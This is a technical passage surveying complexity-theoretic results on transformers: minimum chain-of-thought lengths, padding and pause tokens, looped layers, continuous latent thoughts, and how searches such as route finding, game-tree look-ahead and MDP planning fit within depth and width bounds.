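The content of the tokens also matters. If a chain for parity consists only of dots before the answer, its length must exceed every polynomial in n. Dots carry no intermediate results, so the model effectively answers in a single pass over a longer input. With polynomially many dots, that pass stays within AC0, which cannot compute parity. About 2^n dots are enough, because each dot can test for one possible input.

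### Why parity is hard although it lies in TC0

A hard-attention transformer cannot compute parity in one pass, because one pass can only solve problems in AC0, and parity is in TC0 but outside AC0. Softmax transformers need a different explanation, since weights that compute parity exist even with two layers and no chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, based on a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin about average sensitivity.

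The sensitivity of a function on an input is the number of single bits that would change the output if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For parity of ten bits, the average sensitivity is 10, because flipping any bit changes the output on every input. For checking that ten bits are all 1, it is about 0.02, because the input of ten ones has sensitivity 10, each of the ten inputs with a single zero has sensitivity 1, and the other 1,013 inputs have sensitivity 0.

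Hahn and Rofin showed that when a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n, the weights that compute it sit in a very sharp minimum of the training loss. Small changes to these weights spoil the result, and ordinary training does not find them for long inputs. A chain of prefix parities avoids this problem because each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

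Amiri and colleagues chose the four problems in the table for their high average sensitivity, so that a chain would be useful in practice even where softmax could in theory do without one. They trained softmax transformers with two layers and two heads on parity for inputs of up to 500 bits, keeping only every kth token of the full chain. Training succeeded up to a k of about 3. This is consistent with a minimum chain length proportional to n, but does not prove one for softmax.

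### An exact count for one layer

*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of steps instead of a growth rate, but only for single-layer transformers. The result uses the rank of a function, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced in 1989 to study how easily an algorithm can learn a function from examples.

A decision tree computes a Boolean function by reading one input bit at each node until it reaches a leaf marked with the output. Each leaf has rank 0. If a node's two branches have different ranks, the node gets the larger one, and if both have rank r, it gets r + 1. The rank of the tree is the rank of its first node, and the rank of a function is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it.

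To check that n bits are all 1, a decision tree can read them in order and stop at the first zero. The last node has two leaves below it, so its rank is 1. Every earlier node has a leaf on one side and a subtree of rank 1 on the other, so its rank is also 1. A decision tree for parity must read all n bits on every path. The two subtrees below each node have equal rank, so the rank goes up by one at each level from the leaves and reaches n at the root.

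Barceló and colleagues prove that the rank of a function is exactly the number of tokens, including the answer, that a transformer with one layer and one hard-attention head needs to compute it. In a single layer, the score of an input position depends only on the symbol there, the position's number and the token that does the attending. The head therefore in effect goes through an ordered list of claims, such as "bit 3 is 0" or "bit 7 is 1", and picks the first true one. The token written next can determine the list for the following step. Rank equals the number of such lists needed in the worst case, a definition that also covers inputs that aren't bits.

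The theorem holds for any width and precision. With H heads, the model can consult H lists per step, so the number of steps falls by a factor of at most H.

### Composition on five entries

Barceló and colleagues' main example is repeated lookup in one table. The input lists f(1), …, f(n), each a number from 1 to n, and the task is to apply f t times, starting from 1. This differs from the composition problem of Chen and colleagues, which has several tables and allows no chain of thought.

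For n = 5, t = 2 and the table 3, 1, 4, 5, 2, two steps are enough. The first list is "f(1) = 1", "f(1) = 2" and so on, and its first true claim is f(1) = 3. The second list has the same form for f(3), and its first true claim is f(3) = 4, so the answer is 4.

Suppose someone says they can solve the problem in one step, using a list of claims that begins f(2) = 1, f(1) = 3. If the first true claim is f(1) = 3, the model has to give a fixed answer, say 4. The table could be 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, which makes f(2) = 1 false and f(1) = 3 true. The model then answers 4, but the correct answer is f(3) = 2.

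The same argument shows that any single list gives a wrong answer for some f. Let f(i) = j be the first claim in which j is not 1, and let o be the model's answer when this is the first true claim. With five numbers, there is always a number y other than 1, i, j and o. Suppose f(i) = j and every other entry is y. All earlier claims have the form f(…) = 1, so they are false, and the model answers o. But applying f twice to 1 gives y, whether or not i is 1, so the model is wrong.

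In general, one head needs exactly t steps whenever n exceeds 2t. Extra heads don't shorten the chain once n is large enough, because the position to read next depends on the previous result. Finding the position of the kth 1 in a bit string also takes k steps with any fixed number of heads, for large enough n.

### More steps solve more problems

None of these minimums grows much faster than the input length. A chain can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens, so proving that a natural problem in NP needs chains of length n², for example, would also prove that Turing machines need about n² steps to solve it. Complexity theorists have found such bounds extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems.

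However long a chain of thought is, a sufficiently longer one lets transformers solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) show in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for every ε > 0 and every well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n, transformers with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps solve strictly more problems than transformers with about r(n) steps. The theorem assumes average hard attention and logarithmic precision.

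A weaker version follows from alternating Merrill and Sabharwal's two simulations, with t³ as a generous limit on the machine steps that a chain of t tokens requires:

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. TIME(t³) and TIME(t⁹) both lie between CoT(t) and CoT(t⁹), so if the two CoT classes were equal, the two TIME classes would be too, contradicting the theorem. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ chain-of-thought steps than with t. Using the simulations more carefully lowers the exponent to just above 2, but no further.

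Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input. Suppose that every problem solvable in n² steps is also solvable in n steps, and take any problem solvable in n³ steps.

1. Attach n^1.5 stars to each input. An input of 100 symbols gets 1,000 stars, so its new length N is 1,100.
2. The original solver takes about 100³ = 1,000,000 steps. This is less than N² = 1,210,000, so the padded problem needs at most about N² steps.
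3. By the supposition, about N steps are then enough for the padded problem.
4. To solve the original problem, a transformer writes the 1,000 stars itself as chain tokens and then runs the N-step solver. The total grows like n^1.5, which is below n².

So n² steps would solve everything that n³ steps solve, and by the supposition n steps would too. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the weaker version. If the supposition concerns n^1.01 instead of n², reaching the contradiction takes ten rounds.

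Padding is routine for Turing machines but harder for transformers, because attention covers the padding stars too. In step 2, the construction lowers the stars' attention scores so far that later tokens do not attend to them. It also copies the result at the last real symbol to the last star, where generation starts. In step 4, extra layers use position numbers to ensure the right number of stars before the solver begins.

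The proof is by contradiction and does not identify a problem that needs the extra steps. It also does not cover chains shorter than the input, because writing the padding already takes at least n tokens. Le and colleagues leave that case open but expect a similar hierarchy. The theorem does not distinguish a cap of 10,000 tokens from one of 20,000, because both classes ignore constant factors.

### Choosing a cap

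Constant factors in the minimum number of tokens can decide whether a real cap rules out a problem. For example, the parity of 131,072 bits has rank 131,072, so a hard-attention transformer with one layer and 64 heads needs at least 131,072 / 64 = 2,048 tokens to compute it. 2,048 tokens are also enough, because each step can add 64 bits to the running parity. A cap of 1,000 tokens therefore prevents this model from solving the problem.

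With three such layers, the same cap rules out nothing. In the first layer, each position combines its own bit with the 64 before it. In the second, it combines 65 of these results, which covers 4,225 bits, and in the third it covers 274,625. The last position therefore has the parity of the whole input after one pass, with no chain. This is consistent with the theorem of Amiri and colleagues, which requires the chain to grow in proportion to n only once inputs are long enough. Their proof guarantees a minimum of only about n/(cHL) tokens, and c is so large that cHL is about 880 million even for two layers with one head each, using the values that illustrated Hahn's proof earlier.

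These minimums do not rule out shorter chains for softmax models, however long the input. For example, one softmax layer computes the majority of n bits without a chain, while a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of length proportional to n. The hard-attention minimum follows from the general argument because fixing a tenth of the bits never determines which value is in the majority.

Some limits on chain length do apply to softmax attention. Barceló and colleagues cite a result by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou that single-layer models need a number of steps proportional to t for t-fold composition when t = √(n/(dHp)), where dHp again measures the size of the layer. In the earlier example, where dHp = 131,072, an input of 131,072 tokens gives t = 1, and t reaches 32 only at about 134 million tokens. Some other problems provably lie outside P, so no chain of polynomial length solves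 them with either kind of attention. One is deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalised to an n × n board, which Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 to need exponential time. This result also concerns growing boards, so it sets no minimum number of steps for an ordinary chessboard.

If a known chain for a problem fits within the cap on steps, there is reason to assume the problem can still be solved. If the cap is below every known chain, the minimum chain lengths for hard-attention transformers suggest what may be difficult for a trained model, but the designer has to test the model itself to find out. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic transformers could learn chains for their four problems that grow more slowly than the input.

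## Loops, padding tokens and continuous thoughts

A cap on chain-of-thought tokens limits only the computation that passes through text. Designers can also add computation that produces no readable text by appending blank tokens to the input (padding), running the same layers several times within one forward pass (looping), or feeding the model's last internal vector back as its next input in place of a token (continuous thoughts). Padding adds width and looping adds depth. Continuous thoughts add depth one pass at a time, as text tokens do, but each step can carry much more information than a token.

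### Padding adds width

Padding tokens, like the dots in the parity example, lengthen the input to a single pass. They give each layer more positions to compute at but don't add layers, so a pass with polynomially many padding tokens stays within TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove the converse, that transformers with average hard attention, a fixed number of layers and polynomial padding can compute everything in TC0. The proof uses a logic whose formulas describe an input by its positions, such as i and j. A formula can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", and it can say "for some i", "for every i" or "for most pairs (i, j)". Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that these formulas define exactly the problems in uniform TC0, so the proof only has to show that a padded transformer can evaluate any of them.

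On an input of length n, a formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments of positions to variables, and the transformer uses one blank token for each. For example, the formula "for some i and some j, i comes before j and both hold a 1" has two variables, so on the input 0110 the transformer needs 4² = 16 blanks, one for each pair (i, j).

1. Each blank works out its own pair from its position number, fetches the two symbols and checks the condition. It is true only at the blank for (2, 3).
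2. To evaluate "for some j", each blank averages the results of all blanks with the same i. The four blanks with i = 2 get 1/4 and the others get 0. Anything above 1/8 counts as true.
3. To evaluate "for some i", each blank averages the new results of all blanks with the same j. Every average is 1/4, so the answer is yes.

For "most pairs", the model averages over both variables and compares the result with 1/2. The number of layers depends on the formula's nesting depth, not on n.

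The number of blanks this method needs grows quickly, reaching about a billion for three variables and 1,024 input tokens. If the input and blanks together are limited to 131,072 tokens, the method can handle two variables only for inputs of up to 361 tokens. A cap on total input length therefore restricts padding, although a particular problem may have a solution that uses fewer blanks.

Padding can also undo the effect of causal masking. Merrill and Sabharwal turn an unmasked model with L layers into a masked one by adding L blocks of n padding tokens. Each block attends only to the block before it, which the mask leaves visible. This weakens the unconditional limit on composing functions, because that limit depends on the query coming last. Nine encoder layers can compose sixteen functions, so a decoder of about the same depth should be able to do it too if nine blocks of padding follow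 the query.

### Pause tokens and precision

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* gives matching results for softmax attention. With polynomially many pause tokens (another name for padding tokens), fixed-depth transformers compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision. The construction uses one pause token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. Two layers evaluate one level of gates. The first copies finished values onto the wires, and the second adds the values arriving at each gate and compares the sum with a threshold. The position vectors store the wiring. A short program must generate these vectors, a requirement that Li and colleagues' simulation of circuits does not have.

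Padding enlarges what a transformer can compute at constant precision, at least if each input length may have its own weights. Circuits with n^k gates, for one fixed k, can simulate all transformers without padding, but some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. The question is open at logarithmic precision, where the same argument would need lower bounds for majority circuits that nobody has proved.

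London and Kanade also show that pause tokens cannot replace depth. At constant precision, for any given number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve strictly more problems, even if both may use any polynomial number of pause tokens. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

London and Kanade's experiments suggest that models do not easily learn to use pause tokens. They trained two-layer transformers on the parity of 20 to 300 bits, and none did better than chance when trained only on the final answer. They then added hints by requiring the pause tokens to report whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. With these hints and n pause tokens, masked models learned parity well. Masked models without pause tokens, which got hints about the parity of each prefix, did no better than chance by 100 bits. London and Kanade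 argue that ordinary training data rarely contain such parallel hints, because people write reasoning as a sequence of steps.

### Looping adds depth

A looped transformer has s initial layers, a block of r layers that it runs R times, and t final layers, so a single pass applies s + rR + t layers in sequence. The block's output at each position becomes its input for the next run. Results from the block's later layers can therefore return to its earlier ones within a single pass. An ordinary transformer can do this only by generating a token.

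If R is fixed, the model is an ordinary fixed-depth transformer in which some layers share weights, and the TC0 bound applies. The class changes when R grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomial padding and about (log n)^d repetitions, where d is at least 1, transformers compute exactly TC^d. They cannot compute more, because each repetition corresponds to a constant-depth majority circuit, and stacking (log n)^d of these gives a circuit of that depth. The proof that they can compute everything in TC^d has three steps:

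1. A padded transformer of fixed depth can translate one problem into another, provided the translation is simple enough. It computes each symbol of the translated input in a separate group of blanks, all in parallel.
2. With log n repetitions, a padded transformer can solve directed connectivity. This problem is complete for NL, so the transformer can solve everything in NL, including everything computable in logarithmic memory.
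3. It can therefore also carry out translations that need logarithmic memory. Under such translations, evaluating majority circuits of depth (log n)^d is complete for TC^d, and a transformer with (log n)^d repetitions can evaluate these circuits level by level.

Svete and colleagues extended this result to constant precision in 2026, where the class is AC^d, which is defined like TC^d but without majority gates.

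| Repetitions, with polynomial padding | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | AC0 | TC0 |
| log n | AC^1 | TC^1 |
| (log n)^d | AC^d | TC^d |
| Any fixed power of log n | NC | NC |

The two columns have the same entry in the last row because extra loops can make up for low precision. Two-input gates can compute a majority in depth proportional to log n, so everything in TC^d is also in AC^(d+1).

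These equalities are proved without conjectures, but the claim that more loops solve more problems depends on the conjecture that the classes differ. Problems that are complete for P cannot be solved when the number of loops is a fixed power of log n, unless NC equals P.

### How many layers logarithmic depth takes

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that, for any finite automaton, one looped transformer can process strings of every length n by running a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. The transformer uses the same pairwise method that reduced 1,024 shuffles of the cups to ten rounds.

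Reusing the same layers causes two difficulties. The model has to compute which positions take part in each round, so the proof first shows how a fixed number of layers can divide small whole numbers and find the remainder. Every layer also adds its result to its input, so the repeated block has to erase its intermediate results, or they would corrupt the next round.

If each layer may have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to simulate a finite automaton. Directed connectivity on a map with n junctions takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, n³ blanks and some unmasked attention heads. For each pair (i, j), one token records whether a route of at most 2^m streets leads from i to j. For each triple (i, k, j), a blank checks whether such routes lead from i to k and from k to j. The token for (i, j) then records a route if any of the pair's blanks found a midpoint k. Each round takes two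 layers and doubles the maximum route length.

Solving the formulas for n gives the largest inputs that a model of a given depth can handle with the best possible weights:

| Layers | Symbols an automaton can process | Junctions on a map |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 | About 2.1 billion |

The introduction of Merrill and Sabharwal's paper gives 107 and 440,000 symbols instead of 64 and 262,144, because it leaves out the rounding in the formula.

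An 80-layer model can, in principle, track the five cups through more shuffles than fit into a prompt of 131,072 tokens, so the conditional limit on the cup problem rules out nothing for this model at this length. For street maps, the model reaches the token limit well before the depth limit. A map with n junctions needs n² tokens for the map and n³ blanks, so 131,072 tokens are enough for only 50 junctions, which 30 layers can handle.

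To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers without loops on a version of the cup problem that uses 60 of the 120 arrangements, and recorded the longest series of shuffles each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Tracking n shuffles took about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers, so doubling the number of shuffles took roughly five more layers. By this formula, six layers track about 23 shuffles and 24 layers track about 313. For this kind of task, limiting depth is a much stronger restriction than limiting width. A six-layer model of width w tracked about 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 shuffles, so doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raised the number from about 23 to about 30.

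### Loops in place of a chain of thought

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that T loops can simulate T chain-of-thought steps. They observe that a chain of thought is a kind of loop, since the model reruns the same layers to add each token. A looped model with enough blank positions can likewise store a new intermediate result after each repetition. It can also update many positions at once, which a text chain cannot do.

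With polynomially many loops, a transformer can therefore solve every problem in P, the same class that a chain of polynomial length reaches. It can solve no others if one set of weights serves all input lengths and the padding is polynomial, because an ordinary computer can simulate each loop in polynomial time. Capping the text while letting the number of loops grow freely does not limit the problems the model can solve, and the intermediate steps are no longer readable.

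A model with few weights can also do deep computation. Saunshi and colleagues trained a single layer looped 12 times to add 32 three-digit numbers, and it was right 99.6% of the time. A model with 12 separate layers, and so 12 times as many layer weights, reached 100%, while a single layer without loops scored 0%. When the task was to follow 32 hops through a text of 256 letters, a single layer looped six times was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 49% without loops. Sanford and colleagues' construction uses seven layers for 32 hops, so its layer count is not a strict minimum for inputs of this size.

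The same group also trained language models of up to a billion parameters. A looped model was worse at predicting text and recalling facts than an unlooped model of the same total depth, but it came much closer on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much serial computation a model can do.

### Feeding a vector back instead of a token

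In a chain of thought, the model turns its final vector into a token, and the next pass starts from that token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which instead feeds the final vector straight into the first layer as the next input. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes both processes with the same recurrence, except that only the text version includes a decoding operation.

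Each continuous thought requires one forward pass, so T thoughts require T sequential passes, as T text tokens do. But a continuous thought can carry more information to the next step. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, compared with 17 bits for a token in the earlier example, although a trained model may use only a small part of this capacity.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows how a search could use this room. The task is again to find out whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets. In the construction, every junction has its own vector, and a continuous thought is a weighted sum of the vectors of all junctions reached so far. At each step, attention finds the streets leaving any junction in the sum and adds the vectors of their endpoints. Suppose streets lead from junction 1 to 2 and 3, from 2 to 4, and from 3 to 5. The first thought contains only junction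 1, the second contains 1, 2 and 3, and the third contains all five.

This is breadth-first search, with the whole frontier (the set of places the search has just reached) held in a single vector. A text chain that writes one junction per token would have to list 2 and 3 separately, or pick one and perhaps come back to the other later. With continuous thoughts, the number of steps depends only on how many streets the search must follow in sequence.

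The sum records which junctions the search has reached but not how it got there, so returning the route takes further computation. A vector also needs at least N bits to represent every subset of N junctions, so one with 65,536 bits cannot do this for more than 65,536 junctions. Rounding and overlap between the junctions' vectors would lower the limit in practice.

The construction uses hand-set weights, but *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives some evidence that training can find such a solution. It analyses how a simplified two-layer transformer learns the route task with continuous thoughts. One quantity in the attention scores measures how strongly the model follows streets that leave the junctions it has reached. Under mild assumptions, this quantity stays bounded during training, so the model keeps several candidates instead of committing to one too early. The result is for a small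 model trained on one task, so it does not establish that large language models search this way.

### Keeping the text and adding a vector

A model can also return a vector and a token together. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the sampled token with the final vector h from the previous step. If e is the token's vector, the next input is

(W h) ⊙ σ(V e),

where W and V are trained matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The previous vector supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each component gets through. The model still writes ordinary text, and the extra operations add less than 1% to the cost of a pass.

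Training such a model is harder than running it, because a transformer normally trains on all positions of a text at once, and here each position needs the finished vector from the one before. Wang and colleagues therefore run the whole text through the model several times, each time passing every position's final vector to the position on its right. Most of the training uses a single pass. With only one or two passes per batch, the model became unstable over longer runs. With three passes in 3% of the batches, it stayed stable even over 1,000 rounds of feedback, though they do not know exactly why so few are enough.

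Their models had a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and often wrote shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues had predicted the shorter reasoning, since a model that can keep intermediate results in the vector doesn't have to write as many of them down.

This design does not add serial depth during generation, because a model with L layers that writes T tokens runs TL layers in sequence with or without the returned vector. A cap on tokens still limits the length of the computation, but less of the computation is visible in the text, which matters when counting opaque serial depth. Depth does increase if the model reads the prompt twice and uses the vectors from the first reading in the second, which improved results.

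*Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026), a follow-up, widens the connection further. Besides the final vector, each part of a layer receives outputs that it and deeper parts produced at the previous position. Serving software has so far been able to assume that intermediate results only move upwards through the layers, but this design breaks that assumption throughout the network.

### Where latent steps beat text

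Loops and continuous thoughts need fewer steps than text when much of a computation can run in parallel. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a computation as a graph in which each node computes one value from earlier ones. A text chain can evaluate the graph one node at a time, as in Li and colleagues' construction for circuits. Loops and continuous thoughts can evaluate all nodes at the same depth together, so their step count is proportional to the graph's depth. In the earlier sum of 1,024 numbers, the 1,023 additions can be arranged in ten levels.

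Xu and Sato turn this into a separation between complexity classes. With (log n)^k steps, logarithmic precision and polynomial width, both kinds of latent reasoning compute exactly TC^k. Text chains with the same number of steps stay within TC^(k−1). To prove the limit on text chains, they divide the chain into (log n)^(k−1) segments of about log n tokens each. A constant-depth circuit can simulate each segment, by Li and colleagues' result on short chains. For n = 1,024 and k = 2, a chain of 100 tokens becomes ten segments of ten. Latent reasoning is therefore strictly stronger than text chains with the same number of steps if TC^(k−1) differs from TC^k.

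The comparison favours latent steps by allowing the width to grow polynomially and the weights to differ for every input length. A continuous thought has to hold all the values of one level in a single vector, so a level with a million gates needs a vector with room for at least a million bits. Fixed-width models lose this advantage once a level has too many values to fit. The comparison also favours latent steps by counting a loop as one step, although a loop recomputes every position while a text step computes only one. Xu and Sato defend this by pointing out that the two take similar time on parallel hardware, but under a cap on total operations, a loop can use up much more of the limit than a token.

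They also trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 text steps | 64 text steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Connectivity on 32 junctions | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

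On the permutations, six loops (log₂ 64) were enough for 100% accuracy, while text needed 32 steps. On connectivity and edit distance, however, 64 text steps gave slightly higher accuracy than eight loops, so the experiments show that looped models need fewer steps but not that they reach higher accuracy. The experiments also do not test continuous thoughts, because Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train and used looped models throughout.

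### Where sampling beats deterministic steps

When a model writes text, it usually samples each token at random, and later steps can build on that choice. Loops and Coconut's continuous thoughts, as Xu and Sato define them, involve no randomness until the model produces an output token. Text therefore has an advantage on problems where random trials help, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has.

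For example, three settings of the bits a, b and c satisfy "(a and b) or (b and c)". Each condition has two solutions, so listing them by condition gives four entries, with the setting where all three bits are 1 appearing twice. A method by Karp, Luby and Madras draws one of the four entries at random and counts it as a hit unless its setting also satisfies an earlier condition. Three of the four entries are hits, so over many draws the share of hits approaches 3/4 and the estimate approaches 4 × 3/4 = 3. With many bits and conditions, listing all solutions takes too long, but a modest number of draws still gives a good estimate. A transformer can write down each draw in a text chain and keep a tally there.

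No known deterministic method has the same guarantee of coming within any chosen percentage of the true number in polynomial time. Xu and Sato assume that for some problems of this general type, no such method exists. Under that assumption, text chains of polynomial length can approximate numbers that polynomially many latent steps cannot. The same holds for sampling solutions with nearly equal probability, because such sampling and approximate counting can be reduced to each other.

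This assumption is weaker support than the conjectures about circuit classes, because many complexity theorists expect the opposite. They believe that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this also holds for questions such as "is the number of solutions clearly above t?", a deterministic algorithm can approximate the number of solutions by testing a series of values of t. Sampled text would then have no theoretical advantage, though it might still have a practical one if nobody knew such an algorithm.

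Xu and Sato asked text models and looped models for random colourings of a graph in which neighbouring vertices have different colours. The text models came closer to giving every valid colouring the same probability, while the looped models favoured a small group of colourings.

Newer latent methods can sample too. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes NF-CoT, a method by Tu and colleagues that learns a probability distribution over continuous thoughts and draws each thought from it. The proof of the separation requires latent steps to be deterministic, so the separation does not cover methods like this. A model therefore does not have to write its steps as text just because it counts by random trials.

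## Which kinds of search fit within which bound

A limit on depth, width or chain length rules out a search only if the search needs more of that resource than the limit allows. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, distinguish "wide" problems, whose parts can be solved at the same time, from "deep" ones, where each step needs the result of the last. In their example, an easy Sudoku has many blanks that can be filled in independently, while the blanks in a hard one depend on each other.

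Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial otherwise. This distinction is too coarse for judging what a single forward pass can compute, because a forward pass stays within TC0, which is believed to be much smaller than NC.

### A method for sorting searches

Four steps are enough to place most searches:

1. **Write the search down** as a set of candidates, a scoring rule and the dependencies between steps. A step depends on another if it needs the other's result, for instance when the scores so far determine which candidates to try next.
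2. **Find the longest chain of dependencies.** Its length is the number of serial steps, including those inside the scoring rule.
3. **Count the candidates that have to exist at the same time.** This is the width, and it matters whether it grows polynomially or exponentially with the input.
4. **Compare the problem with a known complete problem.**

The first three steps describe only one procedure, and another procedure for the same problem may have a shorter chain. Liu and colleagues suggest that a problem is probably inherently serial if solving it seems to take a long chain of simple steps, each depending on the ones before. This rule can mislead, because tracking the shuffles of the five cups seems to take such a chain, but combining the shuffles in pairs gives a shorter one.

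To show that a search is hard, the comparison in step 4 must translate the complete problem into the search. The reverse translation shows only that the search is no harder than the complete problem. For example, a majority vote can be rewritten as a circuit to evaluate, but that doesn't make majority P-complete. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo's 1991 catalogue of P-complete problems is a good place to look for a match.

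### Picking the best from a list

Suppose a prompt describes 1,024 candidates. A circuit can score them all in parallel, then find the best one by comparing all pairs. Selecting the best one adds only a few levels of gates, so the search is in TC0 if the scoring rule is in TC0.

The prompt doesn't have to list the candidates. If c log n bits are enough to describe each one, there are at most n^c of them, and a padded transformer can use one blank token for each. Choosing the best three of 1,024 items means scoring about 178 million combinations, a number that grows polynomially with the number of items, but choosing the best subset of any size means scoring 2^1,024 subsets, and that number grows exponentially.

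Searching a short list may still require deep computation, because the scoring rule may be hard to evaluate. If scoring a candidate means evaluating a circuit that the candidate describes, the problem is P-complete even with one candidate.

### Looking a few moves ahead

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks ahead d plies (moves by one side) can list all of the roughly 35^d lines of play, score the final positions and work backwards. It takes the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

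| Plies | Lines of play |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 42,875 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 |

The number of levels depends only on d. If d is fixed, the number of lines is polynomial in the number of legal moves, so the search stays within TC0 if the scoring rule does. If the look-ahead grows with the size of the board, the number of lines grows exponentially and the argument no longer works. Even with d fixed, a real model would run out of token positions long before it ran out of layers. With one line per position, 131,072 positions are enough for three plies but not for four.

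Chess programs avoid most of this work by skipping lines that cannot change the result. With moves in the best possible order, a six-ply search evaluates only 85,749 final positions instead of 1.8 billion. But the program needs earlier scores to know which lines to skip, so pruning lengthens the chain of dependent steps. Pruning therefore suits a system with many serial steps and little parallelism, unlike a forward pass, which does a lot of work in parallel but has few serial steps.

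Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results so far to decide where to expand the tree of moves, also has long chains. Liu and colleagues cite data on the board game Hex, where players got stronger as this search expanded more positions, and attribute the improvement to serial computation. But expanding more positions also increases the total work, so the data do not show whether the improvement came from more serial computation or more total work.

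### Finding a route

Breadth-first search on a map of one-way streets extends all routes by one street per round. On a map of 1,000 junctions, it may need 999 rounds if the junctions form a single line. Repeated squaring needs only ten rounds because each round doubles the maximum length of the routes it covers.

The method starts from a table A in which A(i, j) is 1 if i = j or a street leads from i to j. Squaring the table means computing

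A²(i, j) = OR over all k of [A(i, k) AND A(k, j)].

The new entry is 1 if one can get from i to j in at most two streets, with k as the junction in between. Each further squaring doubles the limit, to four streets, then eight. Suppose a map has four junctions, with streets from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Each row below shows which junctions one can reach from the junction on the left.

| From | A: at most 1 street | A²: at most 2 | A⁴: at most 4 |
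|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

A²(1, 3) is 1 because A(1, 2) and A(2, 3) are both 1. A²(1, 4) is 0 because no junction is one street from both 1 and 4. The second squaring gives a route from 1 to 4 because A²(1, 3) and A²(3, 4) are both 1.

With 1,000 junctions, ten squarings are enough, because they cover routes of up to 1,024 streets and the longest route that repeats no junction has 999. Each squaring takes one level of AND gates and one level of OR gates, so the whole computation has 20 levels. With two-input gates, each OR takes ten levels, and the total is 110.

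Repeated squaring keeps the circuit shallow by making it wide. Each squaring uses 1,000³ = 1 billion AND gates, or 10 billion for all ten. Breadth-first search on a map with 5,000 streets looks at each street once, so it does about two million times less work. The looped transformer that Merrill and Sabharwal built for this problem would need only 38 layers for 1,000 junctions, but it would also need a billion blank tokens.

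Small changes to the question can matter more than the size of the map. Ten rounds are still enough to find the cheapest route if addition replaces AND and taking the minimum replaces OR. But squaring fails for the delivery-round problem, which is to find a route that passes every junction exactly once, because two halves that each repeat no junction may still share one. That problem is NP-complete.

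### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Planning without chance is a form of route finding in which states are junctions, actions are streets, and each street has a reward. Squaring a table of best rewards ten times, with addition in place of AND and the maximum in place of OR, gives the highest total reward over 1,000 steps.

In a Markov decision process, an action determines only the probabilities of the next state. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward from state s with t steps left, r(s, a) the immediate reward for action a, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′. Then

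V_t(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(t−1)(s′)],

where the sum runs over all states s′. Each round is a set of sums and comparisons that can all run in parallel, but it needs the values from the round before, so planning 1,000 steps ahead this way takes 1,000 rounds.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a Markov decision process is P-complete. This holds for planning over a limited number of steps and for two versions with no end, one where later rewards count less and one that averages costs over time. They also showed that all three can be solved quickly in parallel when actions have no random effects.

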